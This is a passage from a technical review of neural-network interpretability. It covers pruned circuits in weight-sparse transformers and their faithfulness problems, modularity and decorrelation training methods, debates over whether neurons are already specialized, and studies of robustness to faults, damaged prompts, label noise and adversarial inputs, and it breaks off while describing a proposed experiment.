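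The pruning procedure gives every node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the node and 0 if it does not. Gradient descent then adjusts the switches to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m) + \beta \sum_i m_i,$$

so each node has to reduce the task loss by enough to justify its place. A node that is switched off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

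The circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A circuit is sufficient if the task loss stays low when every other node is frozen, and necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins performance. The necessity test is more informative about redundancy, because freezing the circuit would do little harm if the rest of the network contained a complete spare.

### How the model closes a string

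The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string must end with the same kind of quote that opened it, so the model's prediction of the closing quote has to depend on the opening one.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to attend back to the opening quote and the second neuron's signal to copy its type, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

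The function depends on very few components, but those components may also serve other functions. This circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues found that some of these nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

Another circuit provides better evidence that an explanation can be true. It closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model write only one closing bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. The dilution attack worked on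 the circuit, the complete model, and dense models of similar ability.

Their account of this circuit omits some redundancy, however. Two successive attention layers write closely related signals to the channel that tracks nesting depth. Zeroing the later layer's contribution raised the model's general loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the earlier one raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues therefore deleted the later contribution from the circuit and strengthened the earlier one to compensate. This is a reasonable simplification, and they report it openly. But someone using the simplified circuit to predict the effect of damaging the earlier layer would not know that the later layer carries a similar signal.

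### Sixteen times smaller, a hundred times dearer

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. By comparison, Kerce and Fox's separated streams raised the loss by about 3%.

Much of the inefficiency of sparse training comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On the H100, a processor widely used for AI, the circuits for block multiplication can do roughly 16 times as many operations per second as the circuits that can skip zeros. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

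Gao and colleagues describe a frontier between capability, measured by pretraining loss, and interpretability, measured by circuit size. If the total number of weights is fixed, zeroing more of them makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. If the number of nonzero weights is fixed instead, widening the model improves both capability and interpretability. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron ends up with fewer of them. So isolation need not reduce capability if the designer can use a larger network. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

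Using a small sparse model to study an existing dense one might avoid this drawback. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quote. A second experiment, involving the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that the dense model processes it with the same circuit.

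### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories and mostly reproduced the comparison of circuit sizes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, one about matching a pronoun to a name and the other a simplified version of the drink sentence. On a third task, about ending a sentence with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

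The researcher then tested whether the pruning procedure would find a circuit for a nonsense task. The circuit had to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, instead of "he" and "she". The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced the required word more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and it appears to explain a behaviour that the model does not have.

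Even for the real tasks, the pruned circuits sometimes worked differently from the model they came from. In the pronoun circuit, the original attention head attends to the name, but the pruned version attends equally to every earlier word. This works only because the remaining nodes happen to be inactive on everything except names. In the circuit for question marks, one node distinguishes questions from statements after pruning but not in the intact model. A researcher who labelled that node from the circuit would describe a function it has only when the other nodes are removed.

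The most serious failure occurred on new inputs. In the simplified drink task, the model has to choose a pronoun that matches the first of two names. The pruning data contained only pairs with one man and one woman, so a second rule, choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name, would also work. Only the first rule works when both people are the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on the same-gender prompts, which suggests that they used the second rule.

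Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many circuits can fit one behaviour even when the search is sound, but the circuits they found largely worked on one another's data. Here, the circuits produced different outputs from the model.

Gao and colleagues recognized that freezing nodes at their averages could mislead, but thought it more likely to make a model look less interpretable than it is, because disturbing a network should usually worsen its performance. The nonsense circuit is evidence against relying on this assumption, since a search can select the rare disturbances that improve performance. However, it does not directly test their circuits, because the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits (with averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes), but later suspected that averages would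 have been more faithful.

### How normalization can hide what pruning discards

Pruning can make a circuit look better than it is by shrinking the normalization divisor, an effect that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair. If the nodes write a total of $c$ towards the right answer and normalization divides the stream by its size $S$, the answer's score is proportional to $c/S$.

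Suppose ten neurons each write 0.3 towards the answer, in a stream of size 30. The score is proportional to their total divided by the stream's size, $3/30 = 0.1$. Pruning keeps one of the ten neurons and deletes most of the unrelated activity, so the stream's size falls to 3. The score is now proportional to $0.3/3$, which is still 0.1. The circuit performs as well as the model, but its diagram shows one neuron doing what ten did. If the divisor had stayed at 30, the score would have fallen to a tenth of its original value, and pruning would have had to keep more of the neurons.

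The researcher tested this explanation by holding the divisor at its value in the intact model, and the circuits became much larger. Some of their apparent simplicity had therefore come from discarding components that share a function and letting normalization compensate. However, holding the divisor fixed did not make the circuits reliably faithful. They generalized more like the intact model in the larger of two models but less like it in the smaller one.

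Another step in Gao and colleagues' procedure could hide a loss in the same way. After pruning, the procedure rescales the output scores to fit the task, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A fixed divisor would not help much if the rescaling could then multiply the weakened answer by ten.

### Removing the rest in random amounts

The effects of deleting different nodes can also cancel out. Let $d_i$ be the change in the output from deleting node $i$, and suppose for simplicity that these changes are additive. Deleting every node outside the circuit then changes the output by $\sum_i d_i$. A search over thousands of nodes can make this sum nearly zero by deleting important nodes with opposite effects. The circuit then seems complete although it omits much of what the model computes.

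Researchers who divide a network's weights into pieces have met the same problem, and their remedy is to stop removing everything at once. If the test removes each outside node by a separate random fraction between 0 and 1, the variance of the resulting change is

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_i d_i^2,$$

which is small only if every $d_i$ is small. Two nodes with effects of +5 and −5 cancel perfectly when both are deleted, but random fractions of them typically shift the output by about 2. An adversarial test goes further and searches for the most damaging combination. In this example it would remove one node, keep the other, and shift the output by 5. It needs some limits, because an adversary free to choose a new combination for every input could break even a true explanation by exploiting random noise. One solution is to make it choose a single combination for a whole batch of inputs. *Interpreting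 Language Model Parameters* sets explanations a strict test of this kind.

Neither version would detect a true backup that the circuit leaves out. If a function has two interchangeable copies and the circuit includes only one, removing any fraction of the other changes nothing, so the circuit passes. The test of necessity would reveal the backup, because the function would survive the removal of the circuit's copy. A faithful account of a redundant network must therefore pass both kinds of test.

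### The pruning is at fault, but is the training?

These failures come from the pruning procedure, and the researcher who found them did not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. The researcher recommended choosing a better measure of faithfulness and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The factor of 16 could shrink. It could also grow, because the search may have more ways to score well with an unfaithful circuit in a dense model, in which case the dense circuits measured so far are too small.

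Some evidence for sparse training does not depend on pruning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights across the whole training distribution instead of one task. A language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the study checked the account on new text. This worked for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse weights are evidently easier to understand, although most still had no satisfactory explanation. The successful predictions about brackets are also good evidence, since a circuit that misdescribed the model would be unlikely to predict its mistakes on unusual inputs.

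### Penalising links between clusters

Other methods leave most weights in place and discourage only certain connections. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and measured how much of the matrix's strength lies inside them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

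With two clusters of equal size, random weights would give a $C$ of 0.5. An ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6, even after an algorithm had chosen the clusters to suit it. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with an added reward for a high $C$, using four clusters they fixed arbitrarily in advance.

The researchers tested what each cluster did by switching it off, and then by switching off all the others instead. In the image classifier, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks or ships, but the clusters of an ordinary classifier specialized too. When the language model Gemma was trained further on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialize in either the modular or the ordinary version, and the modular version performed worse. Béna and Goodman likewise found that wiring parts of their two-digit networks separately did not give those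 parts separate functions.

The penalty did reduce the overlap between clusters. In an ordinary GPT-2, three or four clusters could often each predict the same item on their own, whereas in the modular version usually no more than two could. Isolation here removed some redundancy without giving the clusters recognisable functions. The modular clusters were also less capable individually, and GPT-2 got 80% of the items wrong when only one of them was active.

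Circuits in the modular image classifier were about 38% smaller. Golechha and colleagues argue that this is not simply because the penalty deletes weights, since the links it discourages make up less than 0.4% of the network. That argument is convincing, but they found these circuits by repeatedly deleting connections that seemed not to matter, so a smaller circuit could also mean that the search discarded more redundant connections.

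### Networks that switch off their own parts

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models to work with few active components. During training, extra weights score the neurons and attention units for each input, and only the $k$ with the highest scores stay active. The training loss is the sum of the losses from two predictions, one made with this restriction and one without it. After training, the extra weights are discarded, leaving an ordinary transformer that runs at the ordinary speed.

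Self-ablation resembles dropout but should have nearly the opposite effect, because it removes the units that seem least relevant instead of random ones. A function can therefore safely depend on the few units that remain.

Ferrao and colleagues measured isolation with an automated search for the circuit behind the drink sentence. The circuit had 79 edges in the ordinary model and 30 in the best self-ablating ones. In one of those models, perplexity rose 15%, from 5.73 to 6.58. Across all eight versions, it rose by 13% to 22%. The top of that range is slightly above the 20% maximum they report, and the increases are hard to reconcile with their claim in the abstract that the method does not compromise performance.

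The circuits also did not shrink steadily as the restriction tightened, as they should have if the restriction itself controlled isolation. When each layer made its own selection, keeping eight, four, two and one units gave circuits of 36, 30, 54 and 36 edges. Differences between training runs may explain some of this variation. The search also used the same threshold for every model, so a model that performed the task less strongly could have had fewer edges above it without being better organized.

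### Deciding which weights learn from which data

With cluster penalties and self-ablation, training determines what each part of the network does. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, assigns the functions in advance. According to Ferrao and colleagues, it masks the training updates so that particular data change only designated parts of the network.

Roland and colleagues apply the same principle with removable modules, and Shilov and colleagues apply it with reserved neurons. Both methods moderately reduce general performance. Both groups measured isolation by removing these parts and observing what happened, which is a much more direct test than measuring the size of a circuit.

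### Forbidding units to fire together

Mark Oskin of the University of Washington reported in July 2026, in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, that a single extra penalty can reduce reuse and increase independence with no loss of quality. His models have 125 million parameters, and each unit takes two signals between 0 and 1 and computes something like "A and B" or "A and not B".

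Before Oskin added the penalty, the "A and B" units were highly redundant. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65, which nearly doubles perplexity. To test whether the units were copies or each held a small piece of something larger, Oskin removed a whole layer's set and restored an approximation built from a limited number of patterns. In the first layer, four patterns recovered 95% of the effect, so about 180 units there repeated each operation. Near the end of the network, the same recovery took about 256 patterns. The early redundancy therefore consisted mostly of copies, while the later layers divided their work among many different units.

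The penalty rests on the idea that a unit which serves many purposes will tend to be active whenever the units for those purposes are. If $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between two of the $C$ signals in a layer, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{\lambda_d}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2.$$

Oskin measured how many later units take a given concept as input and how many separate inputs a unit needs. The last column gives the share of signals that are both decisive (usually near 0 or 1) and responsive to the input.

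| Penalty strength $\lambda_d$ | Average correlation | Readers per concept | Inputs per unit | Decisive and responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 70.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2% |

A few concepts fed into many later units when there was no penalty. A strong penalty left almost every concept feeding into only one, and each unit combined its own set of many inputs. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 23.9% with the strongest penalty and 23.2% without it. The penalty did not make individual units easier to interpret, since fewer of them were decisive and responsive.

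The practical benefit was in editing. To change a concept in the original model, Oskin had to alter a group of units that were active together, typically 562 of them, and the side effects grew with the strength of the edit. In the decorrelated model, altering a single unit was enough, and the side effects were up to about a hundred times smaller. The smaller side effects are better evidence of isolation than the absence of large groups, which follows directly from penalizing units that fire together.

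However, the decorrelation penalty acts on copies and might not remove backups. A backup that is active only when the main component stops working has little correlation with it in the intact network. The penalty could also miss two units that do the same job on different inputs. To find out whether the decorrelated model still contains substitutes, an experimenter would need to remove the single unit that holds a concept and see whether other units take over.

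The claim that quality isn't lost is also provisional, because each setting had only one training run and the tests used familiar kinds of text. Oskin suggests that shared concepts may help a model combine what it knows in new ways, so a network that rebuilds every concept separately might do worse on unfamiliar problems. Rebuilding concepts also uses capacity, which might matter more if the model were smaller relative to its task.

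### Whether ordinary neurons are already specialized

All of these methods assume that ordinary training leaves functions badly tangled. Oskin's July paper seemed to confirm this with one example. In the phrase "The cat is much bigger than", about 15 components accounted for "than" in the decorrelated model, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary transformer. But in *Through the Looking Glass*, published in September, Oskin (2026) argues that the usual way of counting components greatly exaggerates the tangling.

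Contributions to a word's score can be positive or negative. If some components add 8 and others subtract 7, the net contribution is 1. A count based on the total of 15 must include most of the opposing components, whereas a few large positive ones may account for the net. In the ordinary model that Oskin studied most closely, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net contribution. The model still produced the same word when all but eight of the neurons and attention channels at the final position were set to zero. Keeping eight random components instead never produced that word in 115 attempts. Across twelve models from other developers, the number needed to produce the same word ranged from two to sixteen.

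These numbers are surprisingly small, but they measure what is enough to produce the word under heavy ablation. That test has the same weakness as the pruned circuits, because normalization can amplify whatever remains. It also leaves out the opposing components, some of which, such as the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, contribute to self-repair. An explanation without them could account for the prediction but still be wrong about the effect of damage.

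In the September paper, Oskin trained eight copies of the model with different random starting points, and three turned out badly. All three scored higher than every successful copy on a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal what activates it. A model can be easy to read because it has learned less, so measures of isolation mean little without measures of quality.

In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly against the assumption that neurons are tangled, presenting this as a working hypothesis. Many researchers had turned away from studying neurons because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. A well-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes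 much of the confusion to faults in that model's architecture and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

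*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. The shares were higher in the Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Although the share fell with model size, the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. The number probably matters more than the share to someone trying to follow a computation.

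Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reached a similar view of individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron writes to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

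Isolation requires that a neuron do little besides its main job and that a function depend on only a few neurons. That last result shows that the neuron studies support the first condition better than the second. If dozens of redundant neurons share one clear job, ablating them one at a time can still miss their causal role because the others compensate, though a researcher could more easily recognise which neurons to remove together.

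It is also uncertain how far the descriptions hold beyond the text researchers used to develop them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to the Goodfire work by noting that interpretability was meant partly to anticipate problems in situations nobody has yet seen. The pruned circuits that failed on same-gender names are examples of explanations that fit their data but fail that purpose.

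For some uses, ordinary neurons may already be good enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons selected without extra training steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Removing knowledge from a trained model is harder, and most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide hazardous information instead of deleting it. Readable neurons helped to reveal this. Gradient routing avoids much of the difficulty by deciding where the knowledge will go before the model learns it.

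## Which kinds of robustness isolation weakens or improves

Sparse and modular training can make an intact network predict less well or need more compute to run. Kerce's hypothesis instead concerns a loss of robustness, which might occur when heads are missing but not when prompts are misspelled or training labels are wrong. Hardly any experiments have varied isolation and then damaged the network, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other purposes.

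### Noise in the links between modules

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) tests how well chains of small recurrent networks tolerate noise in their weights. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries its activity forward. In one task, the network reads a stream of ones and zeros and reports whether the last $n$ digits contain an odd or even number of ones, for every $n$ up to some limit. Each time a network learned the task for one value of $n$, the researchers added a module whose internal connections were copied from the first module, and kept training the links between modules.

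Once the networks could handle 40 digits, the researchers added random noise $\Delta$ to each set of links $W$:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \varepsilon\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Networks with larger modules kept more of their accuracy, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to greater redundancy. But linking two modules of $M$ neurons takes $M^2$ weights, or 6,400 for modules of 80 neurons and 400 for modules of 20. The more robust networks therefore used their parameters less efficiently.

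A second training scheme improved both sides of this trade-off. It trained a small generator network to compute each link's weight from the positions of the two neurons and the module, instead of adjusting every link directly. The number of trained parameters barely grew with the length of the task. Networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons also withstood noise better than directly trained networks of the same size. Robustness evidently depends on how a network learns as well as on how much redundancy it has.

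The benefit of larger modules may be smaller than it looks. Dividing by $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ fixes the total amount of noise, so a larger module spreads it over more weights. If the norm is Euclidean, at $\varepsilon = 4.6$ a typical weight changes by 0.23 in a network with 20-neuron modules and by 0.06 in one with 80-neuron modules. The noise was also the same size for both training schemes, although their weights differed in scale. Every network had the same chain of modules, so the experiment tests how robustness varies with redundancy but not with the degree of isolation.

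### Losing a whole subnetwork

Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, varied how the modules connect. They joined 24 recurrent networks of 32 units each and trained the connections between them to classify photographs presented as a sequence. In one layout, named after the global workspace theory of cognition, one subnetwork is a central hub connected to each of the other 23, which have no direct links to one another. A second layout links a random half of all possible pairs, and a third links every pair.

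Before any subnetworks were removed, the random layout was the most accurate, at 68.9%, compared with 62.6% for the hub layout and 53.6% for the fully connected one. Ennis and colleagues then removed each subnetwork in turn. The hub layout was generally the most resistant. After more than half of the removals, it still classified over 50% of images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. But removing the hub ruined its performance.

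This does not fit easily with a simple trade-off, since a layout with few links between modules held up best when most of its modules were removed. This is probably because a missing outer subnetwork affects the others only through the hub, whereas in a densely linked network it changes the input to many of them at once. Subnetworks in the hub layout were also more clearly specialized. The output of one was especially important for recognizing automobiles, while in the random layout almost every subnetwork was necessary for recognizing frogs.

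How robust the hub layout is depends on how failures happen. If every subnetwork is equally likely to fail, the hub fails once in 24 times, but an attacker could choose it every time. Pruning is less risky because an engineer can spare the hub, much as EMO can be pruned to keep the experts that a subject needs. The layouts also differed in size as well as shape. The random network had about four times as many trained parameters as the hub network, and most layouts had only one training run.

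### Flipped bits and indispensable weights

Faulty hardware rarely removes a component cleanly. A high-energy particle or a decaying chip may flip one bit of a number, and the harm depends on which bit. In the 16-bit format float16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into 32,768. A backup helps little against the larger error because it can supply a missing contribution but can't remove the wrong value from the residual stream, whereas von Neumann's majority vote would have discarded that value.

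Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults like these into three language models, including a dense and an expert-based version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5. The two versions were about equally vulnerable to computation faults, which corrupt a value as the model calculates it. The expert-based version was less vulnerable to memory faults, which corrupt stored weights, although its router was a weak point.

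The difference makes sense if isolation confines the damage. Suppose a router sends each token to two of 16 experts and uses them all equally. A faulty weight in one expert then affects only one token in eight, and no other expert has to take over. A computation fault always occurs in an expert that is in use, so isolation doesn't limit it in this way. But Huang and colleagues injected one fault per trial, whereas a mixture of experts usually stores many more weights than a dense model of similar speed and so would suffer more faults at the same error rate per bit.

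Engineers can also add redundancy outside the network's learned functions. *ReaLM* (2025) notes that error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so the hardware can detect and restore a flipped bit, deal effectively with memory faults. For computation faults, Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first word of an answer twice and comparing the results, since errors at that stage are especially harmful. Neither measure makes it harder to find out what a head does, so designers can guard against faulty hardware without giving up isolation.

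A network can also be fragile without being modular. Some language models contain "super weights", individual weights that the whole model depends on. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that they are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two fully open models. Zeroing the largest weights elsewhere could have no effect, so size alone doesn't identify super weights, and it is unclear how many modern models have them. Super weights meet only half of the definition of isolation, because the model depends on very few of them but they don't serve one particular function. Removing one therefore does widespread damage and explains little about how the model works.

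### Recovering from damaged prompts

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged the input instead of the network. They trained small transformers, which had attention heads but no neurons, on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Then they replaced some numbers with zeros and asked the models for the next number in the original sequence. The ten-layer model often gave the right answer, even though the training sequences contained no such errors.

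To test whether particular heads were responsible, they disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer and ran the model on the damaged sequences. A disabled head attended equally to everything earlier in the sequence. The table gives the accuracy with all eight heads disabled, averaged over the ten layers.

| Numbers replaced | All heads working | One layer's heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
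| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

It is unlikely that the average hides a single indispensable layer. If disabling one layer had reduced accuracy to zero at 10% replacement and disabling the others had had no effect, the average would have been about 85%. The test is still mild, because nine layers kept working normally and the disabled heads still passed on an average of what came before. Recovery could depend on heads spread over several layers.

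Garg and Beck also traced where the damage affected the model's output by swapping activity from the undamaged run into the damaged one. In the first layer, a swap at a replaced number had about 20 times as much effect as a swap at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, swaps at intact positions had the larger effect, and eventually the effect was concentrated at the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same broad pattern.

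### Whether the two kinds of repair share a mechanism

Garg and Beck describe self-repair after an ablation as a problem related to, but distinct from, recovery from a damaged prompt. The distinction is useful because recovery relies on redundancy in the prompt, while self-repair relies on the network. A long sequence that rises by two at each step shows its rule dozens of times, so a model can infer the rule from the numbers that remain. One isolated circuit could do that as well as several redundant ones. Some causes of self-repair, such as weaker opposition from other components or a smaller normalization divisor, can raise the score of an answer the model has already found but can't supply a number missing from the prompt.

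Robustness to disabled heads and robustness to damaged prompts could both depend on backup heads. If varied inputs encourage a network to develop backups, a head that takes over when another is missing might also take over when that other head fails on a damaged prompt. Both kinds of damage would then rely on the same spare heads, so combining them should lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Garg and Beck's figures show little sign of this. Replacing 30% of the numbers lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points, and also disabling a layer's heads lowered it by another 2, so any excess was at most about 2 points.

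This is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, since disabling one layer may not have activated any backups. Training also included 10% dropout, which may have helped the model tolerate both kinds of damage.

Garg and Beck already have the models for a better test. They trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half of the numbers replaced. Accuracy then stayed above 50% until about 90% of the numbers were gone, compared with 40% before the extra training, and accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. If models recover from damaged prompts and lost heads through the same mechanisms, this model should also cope better with losing heads from several layers at once. The larger Pythia models, which recover less after losing heads, should also recover less from damaged prompts.

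### Wrong labels and features with one meaning

A network may also need to learn from bad training data. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an image network without labels, froze it, and then trained a simple classifier on its features using labels, some of which were wrong. They compared ordinary features with two kinds of features that each tend to have a single meaning. The first came from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses the activity so that only a few features are active at a time. The second came from a training method that forbids negative activity, which also leaves most features inactive on any one image. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photograph.

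| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | No negative activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A classifier can learn from labels that are 90% wrong when the errors are spread over 99 classes, because the right label is still 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. Features with one meaning also did better on noisy images, and a similar method helped when there were few labelled examples.

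The gains are large, but i­solation may not be what produced them.

 

Zhang and colleagues removed no components, so they did not test whether any function depends on only a few of them. Giving each feature a single meaning also cannot by itself explain the benefit for a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent from zero. Rotating the features could mix all the old features into each new one, giving each many meanings, while keeping every distance between images the same. The classifier would still make exactly the same predictions, because its weights would rotate to match. The benefit must therefore come from something that rotation preserves, such as how far apart the classes lie. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that better separation is the cause.

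Their theoretical example does not settle the matter. The label in it records which of two quantities is larger, and the example compares a feature with one meaning, $x_1$, with a mixed feature, $x_1 - x_2$. They measure how easily a feature separates the two classes by

$$J = \frac{\Delta\mu}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1},$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the distance between the class averages and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the spreads within each class. They prove that the mixed feature has the higher $J$ when the labels are clean, but not once between a quarter and a half of them are wrong. However, $J$ depends on the units. Doubling every value of a feature halves its $J$ without making the classes any harder to tell apart. And the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ always gives the right label, which $x_1$ alone cannot do, however many training labels are wrong.

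### Attacks that exploit overlap

An adversary looks for a small change to the input that causes an error. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked vulnerability to such changes with overlap between features, but left open how much the overlap explains in practice. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activity in one feature interferes with others. Suppose an attacker can change each feature in the input by at most 0.05. Changing the target feature directly moves it by 0.05, while changing 100 other features that each overlap with it by 0.1 moves it by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

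Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When they made each feature rarer in the data, the networks packed more features into those dimensions and generally became easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples made the networks more robust and also reduced the overlap between features, so in these networks overlap and robustness affect each other.

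For ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could change only robustness. They had to estimate overlap indirectly, from how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the network's activity. Reconstruction was more accurate in the robust versions, which fits their hypothesis. But robust training might instead confine the activity to fewer dimensions, which could make it easier to reconstruct without reducing overlap.

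*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better controlled experiment. Its small networks add up the evidence for each class and choose the class with the most, but the evidence passes through a bottleneck whose width the researchers set. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it was narrower, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions predicted from the overlap between classes. In other networks, trained so that one class stayed at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

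The pattern carried over to image classifiers. With ten classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the bottleneck had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial weakness, so removing it would not make every network safe from attack.

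Here the separation that improves robustness is between directions, and rotation also preserves the angles between them. A network could therefore spread every feature over all its neurons and still have no overlap between features. It could also keep spare copies of each feature, but with $d$ dimensions and $r$ independent copies of every feature, only $d/r$ features can avoid overlapping. Redundancy and resistance to attack therefore compete for capacity, though a wider network could have more of both.

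### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

None of these studies measures the tradeoff that Kerce proposed. A direct test would compare models that differ only in how isolated their components are, damage them equally, and record on-target and off-target harm separately.

The experimenter would have to vary isolation and redundancy separately, because changing both at once can't show which one matters. Four kinds of model would be enough, combining shared or separate components with one or three copies of each function. If isolation causes fragility, models with separate components should tolerate less damage than models with shared components and the same number of copies. If a lack of spares causes it, damage tolerance should depend only on the number of copies.

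All four kinds would need the same number of parameters, the same training data and the same accuracy when intact. Each kind would also need about 17 training runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical spread between runs, which is feasible for small transformers.

For each set $S$ of removed components, the experimenter would record two losses of performance $P$:

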